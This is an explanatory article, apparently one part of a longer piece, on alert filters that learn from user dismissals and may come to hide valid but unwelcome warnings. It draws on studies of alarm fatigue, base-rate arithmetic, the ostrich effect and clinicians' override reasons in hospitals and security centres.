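# Filters that learn from dismissals and come to hide unwelcome warnings

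## What a filter that learns from dismissals does, and why people build one

Computer systems in hospitals, offices and security centres send people more warnings than they can read, so many organisations use software to filter them. Some of these filters learn from each person's behaviour, showing more of the kinds of warning that the person acted on and fewer of the kinds they closed or ignored.

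NYU Langone Health, a hospital network in New York, tried such a system in early 2019. In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) describe building it around a single warning, a notice that the patient is due for a shingles vaccine, shown in a tab beside the electronic record.

A doctor opens a patient's record and a notice appears that a vaccine is due. The doctor could order the vaccine or postpone the decision, but closes the notice and continues the visit. The system records this as no response. Once a day, it adds the previous day's visits to its data and retrains a statistical model that predicts how likely the doctor is to respond at each of the next day's appointments. The model bases each prediction on the patient's history and on how often the doctor has responded, both in the past month and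 over a longer period. The system hides the notice when the predicted likelihood is below a cut-off, which the designers set so that about half of all notices are hidden. Each notice the doctor closes tends to lower the predicted likelihood for that doctor's later patients, so eventually the system hides the notice for a patient who is due for the vaccine.

The trial went well by the measures Chen and colleagues chose. They turned the system on every other week for six weeks. It hid 44 per cent of the notices, and doctors ordered about as many vaccines with it on (326 a week) as with it off (331 a week). Chance could easily produce that gap, but three weeks with the system on and three with it off are too few to rule out a small drop in orders.

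### The basic terms

A *warning* is a message that something may be wrong or may go wrong. A *filter* is the part of a system that selects which warnings people see and in what order. It acts on warnings after a detector has raised them and does not change the detector.

A *dismissal* means closing, ignoring, overriding or muting a warning, or rating it down. A *label* is the answer that designers attach to each example a model learns from. In these filters, the label is usually "dismissed" or "acted on".

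A *valid warning* is both true and worth the recipient's attention. A warning can easily be true without being worth attention. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, examined 168 intensive care alarms that had correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. In 93 per cent of them, the rhythm had not lasted long enough to need treatment. Whether a warning was valid has to be judged from the outcome or by an expert. If it were judged by the recipient's reaction, any warning that someone dismissed would count as invalid.

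An *unwelcome warning* is unpleasant to receive, whether or not it is valid. A forecast that a project will miss its deadline is unwelcome to the project's manager even if it turns out to be wrong.

The *miss rate* is the share of valid warnings that the filter hides. If 200 valid warnings arise in a month and the filter hides 10 of them, the miss rate is 5 per cent. Calculating it requires someone to count the valid warnings among the hidden ones, but nobody looks at hidden warnings in day-to-day use.

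### Why hidden warnings draw no complaints

A filter can go wrong by showing a worthless warning or by hiding a valid one. A worthless warning annoys the person who receives it and wastes a few seconds, but they know what to complain about. When a valid warning is hidden, the person who should have received it sees nothing. Any harm turns up later, often somewhere else, and may look like bad luck or a fault in the detector.

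Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how doctors would have responded to the notices that the system hid. Their check before the launch had a related limit. In past data, doctors had ignored 99.77 per cent of the notices that the model ranked in the bottom half. The model was therefore very good at predicting what doctors would do, but the figure does not measure whether those patients needed the vaccine.

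People also adjust filters in response to complaints, and the adjustments build up over years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules that security teams use to spot attacks. When a rule fires too often on harmless activity, its maintainers add an exclusion so that it no longer fires in that circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran think this is usually the sensible choice, because a more precise rule takes a lot of work to write and deleting the rule removes its protection altogether. But maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times, and an estimated 87 per cent of exclusions were still in force three years later. Whoever is dealing with the false alarms has an immediate reason to add an exclusion, but nobody is responsible for removing old ones.

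The Sigma maintainers wrote their exclusions by hand, sometimes with a comment giving the reason. A filter that learns from dismissals makes similar decisions automatically, from labels that contain no reasons.

### Why most warnings are worthless even when the detector is good

People mostly install detectors to catch rare dangers, and rarity alone can make most warnings false. Axelsson works through the arithmetic for a small computer network in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Suppose the network produces 100,000 events a day and two of them are break-ins. The detector catches both and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 1,000. It then gives about 100 false warnings a day and two true ones, so only about 2 per cent of its warnings are true. For two-thirds of its warnings to be true, it could wrongly flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000.

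The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Let *b* be the share of events that are dangerous (the base rate), *d* the share of dangerous events that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. Then:

share of warnings that are true = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In the example, *b* is 0.00002, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0.001. If the detector caught only seven break-ins in ten, the chance that an alarm is real would fall only from about 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Keeping *d* at 1 and cutting *f* to a hundredth of its value would raise that chance to about 67 per cent. When the danger is rare, the chance that an alarm is real depends almost entirely on the rate of false alarms. The same arithmetic applies in medicine. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is 99 per cent accurate, a positive result is right only about 1 per cent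 of the time.

Axelsson assumed these numbers for the sake of argument. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), counted real warnings at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has a security team of nine. The centre's network monitor raised about 134,000 warnings a day from April 2018 to August 2020, and between 24,000 and 25,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022. By then an automatic system dealt with 45 per cent of them, mostly by blocking the source, which left nearly 14,000 a day for people. If all nine team members worked every day, each would have to judge about 1,500 warnings, or one every 19 seconds of an eight-hour shift.

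The later period produced 14.4 million warnings in all:

| Cause of the warning | Share |
|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.01% |
| Attacks that failed | 27% |
| Correct matches on activity that the centre could safely ignore | 49% |
| Cause unknown | 24% |

The large harmless group includes scans by security firms that the centre had hired, and weak encryption keys on old machines that it had decided to leave alone. A more accurate detector would still flag these, because the detections are already correct. The detector lacks the local information needed to tell that they are harmless. The centre runs an unusually open research network, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

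The 0.01 per cent amounts to 1,114 warnings, which came from three attacks. One attack set off 1,101 of them. In another, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. That attack set off one warning, on a day when the centre received 24,921, and the centre caught it through that warning. If only successful attacks count as valid, a filter that hid all 14.4 million warnings would have been right more than 99.99 per cent of the time while missing every successful attack. Overall accuracy is therefore a nearly useless measure of a filter like this.

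Hospital wards have the same problem. Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 intensive care patients over 31 days and counted more than 2.5 million. The audible ones came to 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8 per cent of them false.

### Alert fatigue

Axelsson expected that operators facing such odds would soon ignore every alarm, including the true ones. There were no experiments on computer security staff at the time, so the prediction drew on studies of people who run power stations and other industrial plants. *Alert fatigue* is the usual name for this effect, in which people pay less attention to warnings after receiving too many poor ones. In 2010 a patient in an American hospital had several low heart rate alarms, then a cardiac arrest, and died. None of the staff on the unit recalled hearing the alarms, and the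 federal agency that investigated named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause.

The fatigue has two common explanations, which call for different remedies. One is overload, in which people get so many uninformative warnings that they lack the time to pick out the useful ones. Hiding worthless warnings should help with that. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to a warning simply because they have seen it before. In that case, changing how the warning looks might do more than hiding worthless ones.

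In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 care reminders and about 1,000 drug warnings a year. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 per cent less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline over the following months. These results favour overload, but the study compared clinicians with one another and did not experimentally vary the number of reminders. Earlier research was mixed, and one influential review found no link across studies between the number of warnings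 and the share that clinicians overrode.

### The case for learning from dismissals

Nobody can read every warning at these volumes, so people without a good filter make their own, usually a crude one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes overloaded analysts who write blanket rules to suppress whole classes of warning, or who skim the list by severity score. On hospital wards, according to the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), staff ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient's decline, and in some cases switched alarms off. A decent filter could miss fewer valid warnings than tired people do, and unlike them it can keep a record of what it hid.

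Removing noise may also help the warnings that remain. In October 2025 Google announced a filter for its Chrome browser that withdraws a website's permission to send notifications if the site sends many and the user hardly ever responds. Users respond to fewer than 1 per cent of all notifications, according to Agarwal in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*. In Google's tests the total number of clicks barely changed, and sites that sent few notifications got more clicks than before. But most browser notifications are not warnings, and clicks are a weak measure of which notifications mattered. Similarly, Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that reducing the number of hospital alarms is not enough if the important signals arrive late.

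The filter still needs a way to tell which warnings are worthless. It could learn from which warnings turned out to matter, but there are few such cases. The Illinois centre confirmed 11 successful attacks in about four years, and four of those had set off no relevant warning. Experts can write rules instead, but this is slow. Two of the centre's analysts helped Yang and colleagues go through the warnings category by category, and almost a quarter of the warnings still had no known cause. Fixed rules also treat everyone alike, even though people can respond very differently to the same warning. At NYU, some doctors never responded to the shingles notice, while others responded up to 92 per cent of the time.

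Dismissals have none of these drawbacks. They take no extra work to collect, arrive in thousands every day, and keep up with changes in the work. They also reflect local knowledge that detectors lack. An analyst who closes a warning about a weak encryption key may know that the machine is about to retire and is no longer connected to the public network. Dismissals are the natural data for a filter to learn from when someone has to cut 14,000 warnings a day to a number that nine people can read.

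The argument depends on people dismissing warnings mainly because the warnings are poor, but people also dismiss them for other reasons, such as bad timing. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's record to do something else and getting a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation plan. The prompt may have been valid despite the bad timing. People also avoid information they expect to be bad, even when it would be useful to them, which is known as the ostrich effect. A filter that stores only the label "dismissed" cannot distinguish between false alarms, badly timed prompts and unwelcome news. If people dismiss some warnings because they are true and unpleasant, does a filter trained on those dismissals learn to hide such warnings, and how would anyone find out?

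## Which warnings people turn away from, and why

People who build or audit filters need some idea of which valid warnings people will dismiss because they are unpleasant. *Aversion* here means how much a warning's unpleasantness adds to a person's tendency to dismiss it. Most of the evidence on aversion concerns investors, patients, dieters and children who chose not to look at useful information they could have had for free.

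### Investors who look less after bad news

Galai and Sade coined the term "ostrich effect" in *The "Ostrich Effect" and the Relationship between the Liquidity and the Yields of Financial Assets* (2006), which compared two equally risky investments in Israel. Investors could readily sell government treasury bills, but they could not easily withdraw money from bank deposits. People normally accept a lower return on an investment they can sell easily, yet the bills paid more than the deposits, and the gap was wider in uncertain periods. Taxes, risk and transaction costs did not explain the gap. Galai and Sade suggested that investments people can trade also bring a flow of news about their prices, and that some investors give up income to avoid that news. They inferred this from prices and did not observe investors avoiding news.

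In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) widened the term "ostrich effect" from finance to unwelcome information of any kind. They tested for it using records of how often investors checked their accounts. An investor who hears that the market has fallen can guess that their own savings have fallen too, but has to log in to be sure. The Swedish state pension system had about 10,900 logins a day. When the share index was 1 per cent above its average over the previous four days, people made 120 to 140 more visits to check a balance, an increase of just over 1 per cent. At the American investment company Vanguard, which had about 417,000 logins a day, the same market rise came with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, or roughly 5 per cent. The Vanguard records did not separate logins to look from logins to trade, so Karlsson and colleagues could adjust only for trading in the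 market as a whole.

Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, followed 100,000 individual Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008. The owners received no quarterly statements by post, so logins gave a fairly complete record of when they looked at their accounts. Logins were 9.5 per cent lower after a day when the Dow Jones index fell. Few of these people logged in to trade, as the median investor logged in on 36 days in the two years and traded on one.

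Two results count against the idea that investors simply have less practical use for the information when the market falls. Markets are closed on weekends, so a second look reveals nothing new, yet more people logged in on both Saturday and Sunday if the week had been good. Among investors who held no shares, the pattern reversed. Of those whose logins had a clear link to the market, 67 per cent looked more after a fall. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that a rising share market may feel like bad news to someone who has missed out on it, although bond prices may also have risen when shares fell.

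The effect is far from universal. Sicherman and colleagues tested each of the 100,000 accounts separately and found a statistically clear link between logins and the market in only 13,862, partly because many people logged in too rarely for a test to detect one. Of these investors, 10,962 (79 per cent) looked less after a fall and 2,900 (21 per cent) looked more. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce over 2,000 apparent cases in each direction, so many of the people who seemed to look more may have had no real pattern, but chance cannot explain the number who looked less. People who avoided looking in 2007 also tended to do so in 2008 (the correlation was 0.39), so aversion seems to be partly a lasting trait.

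In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2026) found that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news they already know about their shares. A World Economic Forum article, *What is the 'ostrich effect' and how does it affect your personal finances?* (2018), describes similar selective attention to everyday financial accounts, a pattern that the practical advantages and disadvantages of looking did not explain.

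Choosing not to log in is different from closing a warning that has already arrived. But people often see a warning's title or severity level before its details, much as an investor hears the market news before deciding whether to open the account. If people treat warnings the same way, some will close a warning with an unwelcome title before reading the details.

### Avoidance outside finance

In *'The Ostrich Problem'* (2013), the psychologists Webb, Chang and Benn gathered evidence that people also avoid checking their progress towards their goals. Of the Britons who worried about their finances every day, only 10 per cent checked them at least once a month. One in five people on a weight-loss programme had never weighed themselves before joining. A person with diabetes had stopped using a blood glucose meter because it was "telling me I'm being bad maybe".

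Low rates of checking do not prove aversion, since people also forget or cannot be bothered. Webb and colleagues argue that people have conflicting motives. They want to see themselves accurately and to improve, which give them reasons to check. But they also want to think well of themselves and keep their existing self-image, so they may not check if they expect the answer to threaten either. In *Why Do People Act Like the Proverbial Ostrich?*, Chang, Webb and Benn (2017) asked people why they did not check. The most strongly endorsed reasons included that the information would require them to change their beliefs or to do something they did not want to do, and a valid warning often requires both.

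People start avoiding unwelcome information in childhood. In *Becoming an Ostrich* (2025), Santhanagopalan, Risen and Kinzler ran three experiments with 320 American children aged 5 to 10. One scenario asked children whether they wanted to watch a video about why a certain sweet was bad for their teeth. Older children did not want to know about their favourite sweet but were happy to learn about their least favourite, according to the University of Chicago's *Origins of the 'Ostrich Effect'*. Five- and six-year-olds generally wanted all the information, although they could already tell what would upset them. Risen explains in Chicago Booth Review's *When Should You Choose to Be Ignorant?* (2026) that the youngest children also avoided bad news when the researchers called the task a "happiness game" and made feeling happy the goal, while older children considered their feelings without prompting.

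*Multifaceted information-seeking motives in children* reports different timing. In its five experiments with 521 children aged 4 to 12, a preference for information likely to be positive appeared by age 4 and did not change significantly after that. Both projects found the preference well before adulthood. If avoidance depends on foreseeing how the news will feel, as the results of the happiness game suggest, people are most likely to turn away from warnings whose titles make the bad news obvious.

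### When knowing hurts more than it helps

In standard economic theory, free information can never make a person worse off, because they can always ignore it. Karlsson and colleagues drop one assumption of that theory by treating beliefs as pleasant or painful in themselves, apart from anything the person does with them.

Suppose a manager has heard that a project is running late and now receives a warning containing the full forecast. Let *L* be how much the suspected delay hurts, expressed as the sum of money whose loss would hurt as much. The manager can read the warning or close it:

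- **Reading it.** Knowing hurts more than suspecting, by a proportion *a*, so the pain now is (1 + *a*) × *L*. The manager then adjusts to the news and feels no further pain when the project finishes late.
- **Closing it.** The suspicion still hurts by *L*. The manager has only partly adjusted, so when the delay becomes undeniable a further share *t* of the pain arrives, making (1 + *t*) × *L* in total.

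Reading therefore hurts more than closing by (*a* − *t*) × *L*. Let *V* be what the information is worth to the manager in making decisions. The manager avoids the warning when

(*a* − *t*) × *L* > *V*

Say the suspected delay hurts as much as losing £1,000, with *a* at 0.5 and *t* at 0.2. Reading the warning then hurts as much as losing £1,500, and closing it hurts as much as losing £1,200, a difference of £300. The manager therefore closes the warning if the forecast would help with decisions worth £100, but reads it if they are worth £400. Good news makes *L* negative, so the manager would read the forecast even if it were useless. If *t* were larger than *a*, the manager would want to read bad news straight away. This is the simplest case of the model, which assumes the person is neutral about risk. Karlsson and colleagues also show that a person who dislikes risk may avoid looking when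 the first news is neither good nor bad.

*V* is the value to the recipient. If reading the forecast in time would save the company £50,000 but bring the manager only extra work, *V* is close to zero, and the manager may close the warning despite its value to the company.

Some people will give up money to avoid learning a medical test result. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews an experiment in which Ganguly and Tasoff offered people a test for two types of herpes virus. Five per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the milder type, and 16 per cent did so for the type that most participants considered more serious. For those people, the pain of knowing outweighed the value of the result by at least $10.

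Most participants, however, did not pay to avoid their results, and failing to collect a result is weak evidence of fear. Golman and colleagues also describe a survey of people at high risk of HIV, in which 18 per cent of those who had taken a test did not go back for the result. Only 23 per cent of those who did not return said they were afraid of it. Others may have been reluctant to admit fear, but many people have other reasons for not finding out, even when the news could be terrible.

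People can also misjudge how the news will affect them. In another study in the same review, Smith and colleagues followed patients after bowel surgery. Patients whose operations were irreversible were about as happy as the general population within six months, while those who could still hope for a reversal grew steadily less happy. Someone who closes a warning to avoid distress may therefore prolong that distress.

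### Reasons not to know, some of them good

Golman and colleagues divide the motives for avoiding information into two broad groups. One group concerns feelings. People want to avoid anxiety, disappointment and regret, and to protect optimistic or long-held beliefs. For example, many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable illness, decline the genetic test. They go on to make much the same life decisions as people who have learned that they do not carry the disease, and quite different ones from people who have learned that they do.

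People also avoid information for strategic reasons, because of what it would lead them or someone else to do. This can work well. Because of a policy change in Greece, some school pupils learned their rank before retaking a national exam and others did not. Low-ranking pupils who learned their rank did worse on the retake, by 0.3 standard deviations, than similar pupils who did not, while high-ranking pupils did 0.2 standard deviations better if they knew. In a laboratory study, 32 per cent of participants chose not to find out whether their pay rate for a tedious task was high or low. They did as much work as people who knew they were on the high rate, and more than those who knew they were on the low one.

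Avoidance may even benefit the investors. Sicherman and colleagues found that people who avoid checking their accounts after a fall also trade less in falling markets, which could keep them from selling in a panic. Risen makes a related point about people who would rather not know how many calories are in a dessert. Knowing would change their decision, but it is hard to say whether the mistake is avoiding the number or letting it spoil their enjoyment of a birthday cake.

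These arguments are strongest when the consequences fall on the person who avoids the information. Golman and colleagues note that a bad teacher who never reads the course ratings may be happier, but the students may not be. Many warnings in hospitals and security centres protect someone other than the recipient. When a warning concerns only the recipient, designers have to decide whether to respect a wish not to know.

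### Doubting ambiguous warnings

A person who reads an unwelcome warning can still decide not to believe it. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Ditto and Lopez had students use a paper strip to test their saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The students with the bad result demanded more evidence. They waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

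A stronger claim is that people change their beliefs less after bad news than after equally informative good news. Golman and colleagues cite several experiments in support. Eil and Rao gave people partial feedback on their intelligence or attractiveness and paid them to predict their final scores accurately. People raised their predictions after good feedback but did not lower them as much after bad feedback. Mobius and colleagues found a similar imbalance in beliefs about ability, although people also reacted too little to good news.

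Other researchers dispute this second claim. A common method, from the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues, asks people to estimate their own chance of suffering some misfortune, tells them the average risk, and asks them to estimate again. People tend to revise their estimates more when the average is better than they feared. Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in 2016 that the method can produce this result even when nobody is biased, and demonstrated this by simulating people who updated their beliefs impartially. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that they still found the bias in further tests. In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, from 2019, the economist Alexander Coutts compared news about people's abilities and earnings with news about matters in which they had no stake. People updated unevenly in all cases, which suggests that wishful thinking was not the cause.

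An experiment on climate change suggests another explanation. Sunstein and colleagues gave participants a forecast of warming, then a second forecast that was either better or worse. People who doubted climate change responded only to the better forecast, while people who strongly believed in it responded more to the worse one. Golman and colleagues interpret this as people favouring evidence for what they already think, even when the news is bad.

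The finding that people demand more evidence for unwelcome conclusions is therefore better supported than the finding that they learn less from bad news. Some of this extra doubt is reasonable. A student who feels well has reason to distrust a test that indicates illness, and an analyst who sees 50 false warnings for each true one should doubt every warning, welcome or not. When a warning is ambiguous, people can more easily dismiss it out of aversion, because they can call it a false alarm in good faith.

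### Disliking the messenger

People may also hold bad news against whoever delivers it. John, Blunden and Liu tested this in eleven experiments in *Shooting the Messenger* (2019). In one, another person told participants whether they had won a random draw. Those who heard that they had lost liked that person less, although the messenger had no influence over the draw. The dislike did not extend to bystanders, and merely disagreeing with a message did not produce the same effect.

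John, Blunden and Liu think people dislike a messenger who brings bad news partly because they want to make sense of chance events. The dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected and weaker when recipients learned that the messenger meant well. People who disliked the messenger more were also more likely to suspect bad motives.

A security team that often sends a manager unexpected bad news could lose goodwill even if every warning is correct, and explaining why it sends them might help. The experiments used human messengers, so people may react differently to software. Whether they do matters for any system that learns from ratings, including AI assistants.

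### When bad news attracts attention

People do not always avoid bad news. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023), Robertson and colleagues analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same story, covering about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. This is good evidence that negative wording can attract attention, but most of the stories were about other people and asked little of the reader, so the finding may not apply to warnings about the reader's own project.

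Gherzi and colleagues (2014) pose a more direct challenge, because they too studied investors. They found that investors checked their accounts more after large movements in either direction, called this the meerkat effect and rejected the ostrich effect. Sicherman and colleagues reply that the sample was small and that some of the weekly results fit the ostrich effect. But Sicherman and colleagues' own data also contain a meerkat effect, since logins were lower after ordinary falls but rose again once the market had lost more than about 3 per cent in a day. Even investors who usually looked away logged in more after extreme falls. Falls that large were rare and mostly came during the financial crisis of late 2008, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

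This is consistent with the inequality. A crash raises *L*, but it can raise *V* faster, because there may be urgent decisions to make. It may also narrow the gap between suspecting and knowing, since an investor who has watched the crash on the news has little left to learn. Sicherman and colleagues point out that curiosity alone could explain the logins, since few of the people who logged in went on to trade. Under any of these explanations, aversion is likely to be strongest for moderately bad news, which people can still put off.

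### Which unwelcome warnings are most at risk

People are more likely to turn away from a warning when it concerns them personally, sometimes even when the information is most valuable. Golman and colleagues cite a study of women with possible symptoms of breast cancer. Those whose symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than those whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. Likewise, an analyst may read eagerly about a break-in at another company but put off reading a warning about a machine they set up themselves.

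People are also much less likely to want a warning when there is no remedy. Yaniv and colleagues asked people whether they would want a genetic test and varied the details of the disease and the test. Between 33 and 47 per cent wanted the test when no treatment was available, compared with 80 to 93 per cent when there was one. The prevalence of the disease and the accuracy of the test made no clear difference. These were stated wishes rather than actual choices. The same reasoning may apply to the children in Santhanagopalan and colleagues' experiments. Older children avoided most kinds of unpleasant information but were more willing than younger ones to hear that they had done badly on a test. Santhanagopalan suspects that schools have taught them that they can improve, but nobody has tested that explanation.

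Blame gives people a reason to avoid even a warning they could act on. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, participants chose between a larger and a smaller payment for themselves, and could find out for free how their choice would affect another person. Only 56 per cent looked, and the rest could take the larger payment without knowing whether they had harmed anyone. Organisations can do the same. Golman and colleagues describe a US programme to reduce pollution in Chesapeake Bay that judged its success by a computer model, which showed steady improvement. Water samples showed no discernible change, but little money or attention went to collecting them.

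Having already made a decision can have a similar effect. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave German managers a case about whether a company should relocate, let them decide, and then offered them more arguments on either side in groups of five. Every type of group asked for more arguments supporting the majority's decision than opposing it. The imbalance was greatest in groups where everyone agreed, and smaller when one or two members had decided differently.

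The same warning can be welcome to one person and unwelcome to another. For example, a manager has strong reasons to dismiss a forecast that a project will finish three months late if they promised the original date, have no budget left to speed up the work and can find faults in the forecasting model. A finance director who had no part in the promise and can still move money between projects has good reason to read the same forecast.

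## What a dismissal tells you about a warning

How much a filter can learn from dismissals depends on why people dismiss warnings and how often they are right to.

### Reasons for dismissing a warning

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a warning that appeared in 15 American primary care clinics when a doctor opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The warning recommended a drug and a blood test, and the doctor had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of the 1,243 warnings and postponed another 14.6 per cent. The quotations in this table come from comments that some of the doctors typed.

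| Reason | Example | Does it count against the warning's validity? |
|---|---|---|
| False | "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) | Yes, if the recipient is right |
| Trivial | A comment on a programmer's choice of variable name | Yes |
| Already known | "already discussed" | Only for people who already know |
| Badly timed | "Never met him yet. This field is too early" | No |
| No remedy | "Pt refuses" (the patient refuses) | Only if nobody else can act either |
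| Too much work | A programmer near a deadline skips a suggested repair | Only if the repair costs more than it is worth |
| Someone else's job | "Not PCP" (not the patient's primary care physician) | No, but it went to the wrong person |
| Unpleasant | A manager closes an accurate forecast of a delay | No |

A dismissal plainly counts against a warning only when the warning was false or trivial. Several of the other reasons for dismissing a warning mean that the system should have sent it to someone else or at another time. For example, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital warning that tells doctors to check which medicines a new patient was taking at home. The warning appears too early if a doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished their part. The doctor is right to close it, but someone still has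 to check the medicines.

Some dismissals have no reason behind them. Overriding false warnings can become a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. A habitual dismissal reflects the quality of earlier warnings, so it isn't evidence about the current one.

A warning can also work even when the recipient dismisses it. Samal and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the kidney warning or to work as usual. Those who saw it were more likely to order what it recommended (49.9 per cent against 34.6 per cent), although they overrode most of the warnings and often abandoned orders they had started from the warning. Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors took the advice but placed the order elsewhere in the system. A filter trained on the overrides would count those warnings as failures.

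### How much each kind of dismissal reveals

The list below ranks actions from least to most informative about whether a particular warning was valid. The ranking is a judgement based on how many of the reasons in the table each action rules out.

1. **Silence.** The person may never have seen the message. Silence is also the usual response: in a hospital trial of an AI assistant, users rated only 47 of 815 answers, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*.
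2. **Muting a whole category.** This is a deliberate act and good evidence of what someone thinks of the category. But it also hides warnings that have not yet arisen, so it reveals little about any one of them.
3. **Closing.** The warning probably reached the person, but any of the eight reasons could apply. When 17 phone users had to explain each notification they swiped away, they still considered many of them valuable.
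4. **Snoozing.** This suggests that the timing was wrong and that the person expects to need the warning later. It can also be an easy way out. Doctors in the kidney trial could postpone the warning without giving a reason, and in 18 of 182 cases they postponed it more than once.
5. **Rating it down.** A low rating is more likely to concern the content, but it need not mean that the content was false. Users of the hospital assistant gave reasons for 16 negative ratings. Six complained that something was missing, and only three reported a factual error or an invention.
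6. **Stating a reason.** Only a stated reason can separate a false warning from a badly timed or unpleasant one, provided that people answer carefully and honestly.

Designers cannot ask users to explain every dismissal, because users receive too many notifications. In *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications*, Pielot, Vradi and Park found that phone users received a median of 56 a day.

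The opposite label, "acted on", can be wrong too. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined 382 warnings about prescriptions in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. The computer log listed 182 as accepted because the doctor had withdrawn or changed the order, but patients' records showed that doctors had often placed the same order again within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides brought the override total to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 "accepted" warnings were overrides.

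### How candid stated reasons are

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, compared clinicians' reasons for overriding drug-interaction warnings with what they did next. They examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often in a group of practices near Boston. The most common reason was a promise to monitor the patient as the warning recommended. Reviewers considered 121 of these overrides appropriate, but the clinician had done the monitoring in only 43 of them (35.5 per cent). Clinicians who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases.

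These clinicians may have meant what they said and then forgotten, but their stated reason was still a poor guide to what happened to the patient. Other reasons were more reliable. When clinicians said the patient had already tolerated the two drugs together, enough time had passed to support this in 63 of 78 cases. In another 80 cases, clinicians chose "other" without explaining why, but Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. Many people who give no reason may therefore have one.

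The override reason that bears most directly on a warning's validity is "inaccurate warning". Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, studied its use in the intensive care units of a large American hospital. Clinicians chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, and 471 of the 493 clinicians never chose it. Reviewers examined 93 of these cases and agreed with the override in 61 (66 per cent). They agreed with 40 of 48 overrides of allergy warnings, 21 of 30 for dose warnings and none of 15 for drug interaction warnings. Rehr and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have thought the interactions harmless because intensive care patients are monitored so closely. A filter that treated every "inaccurate warning" override as correct would have mislabelled those 15 accurate interaction warnings as false.

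Staff who must give a reason for overriding a warning will give one, but it may not be true. At a hospital in Jeddah, the system would not let staff override the most serious warnings without choosing a reason from a menu, so *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues, 2022) reports a response rate of 100 per cent for 11,350 warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where staff could skip the question or type anything. It found that they selected no reason for 37.7 per cent of overrides, and that 68 per cent of the reasons they typed were meaningless characters.

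The menus also limit what people can admit. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and listed the reasons clinicians gave. Nearly all are respectable clinical justifications, such as "benefit outweighs risk" or "no reasonable alternatives", and none is "I was in a hurry" or "I did not want to know". Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the coded reasons were claims that the warning was inaccurate. With some, the clinician passed responsibility to someone else, although other users often cannot see the reason.

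Free-text comments can still be useful when someone reads them. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) used them to look for faulty warning rules. Of 120 rules that had each drawn at least ten comments, 62 were broken. Ranking the rules by number of comments was worse than random order at finding the broken ones. A program that learned from the wording did best, and a simple search for irritated comments also worked well.

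### How often dismissals agree with expert judgement

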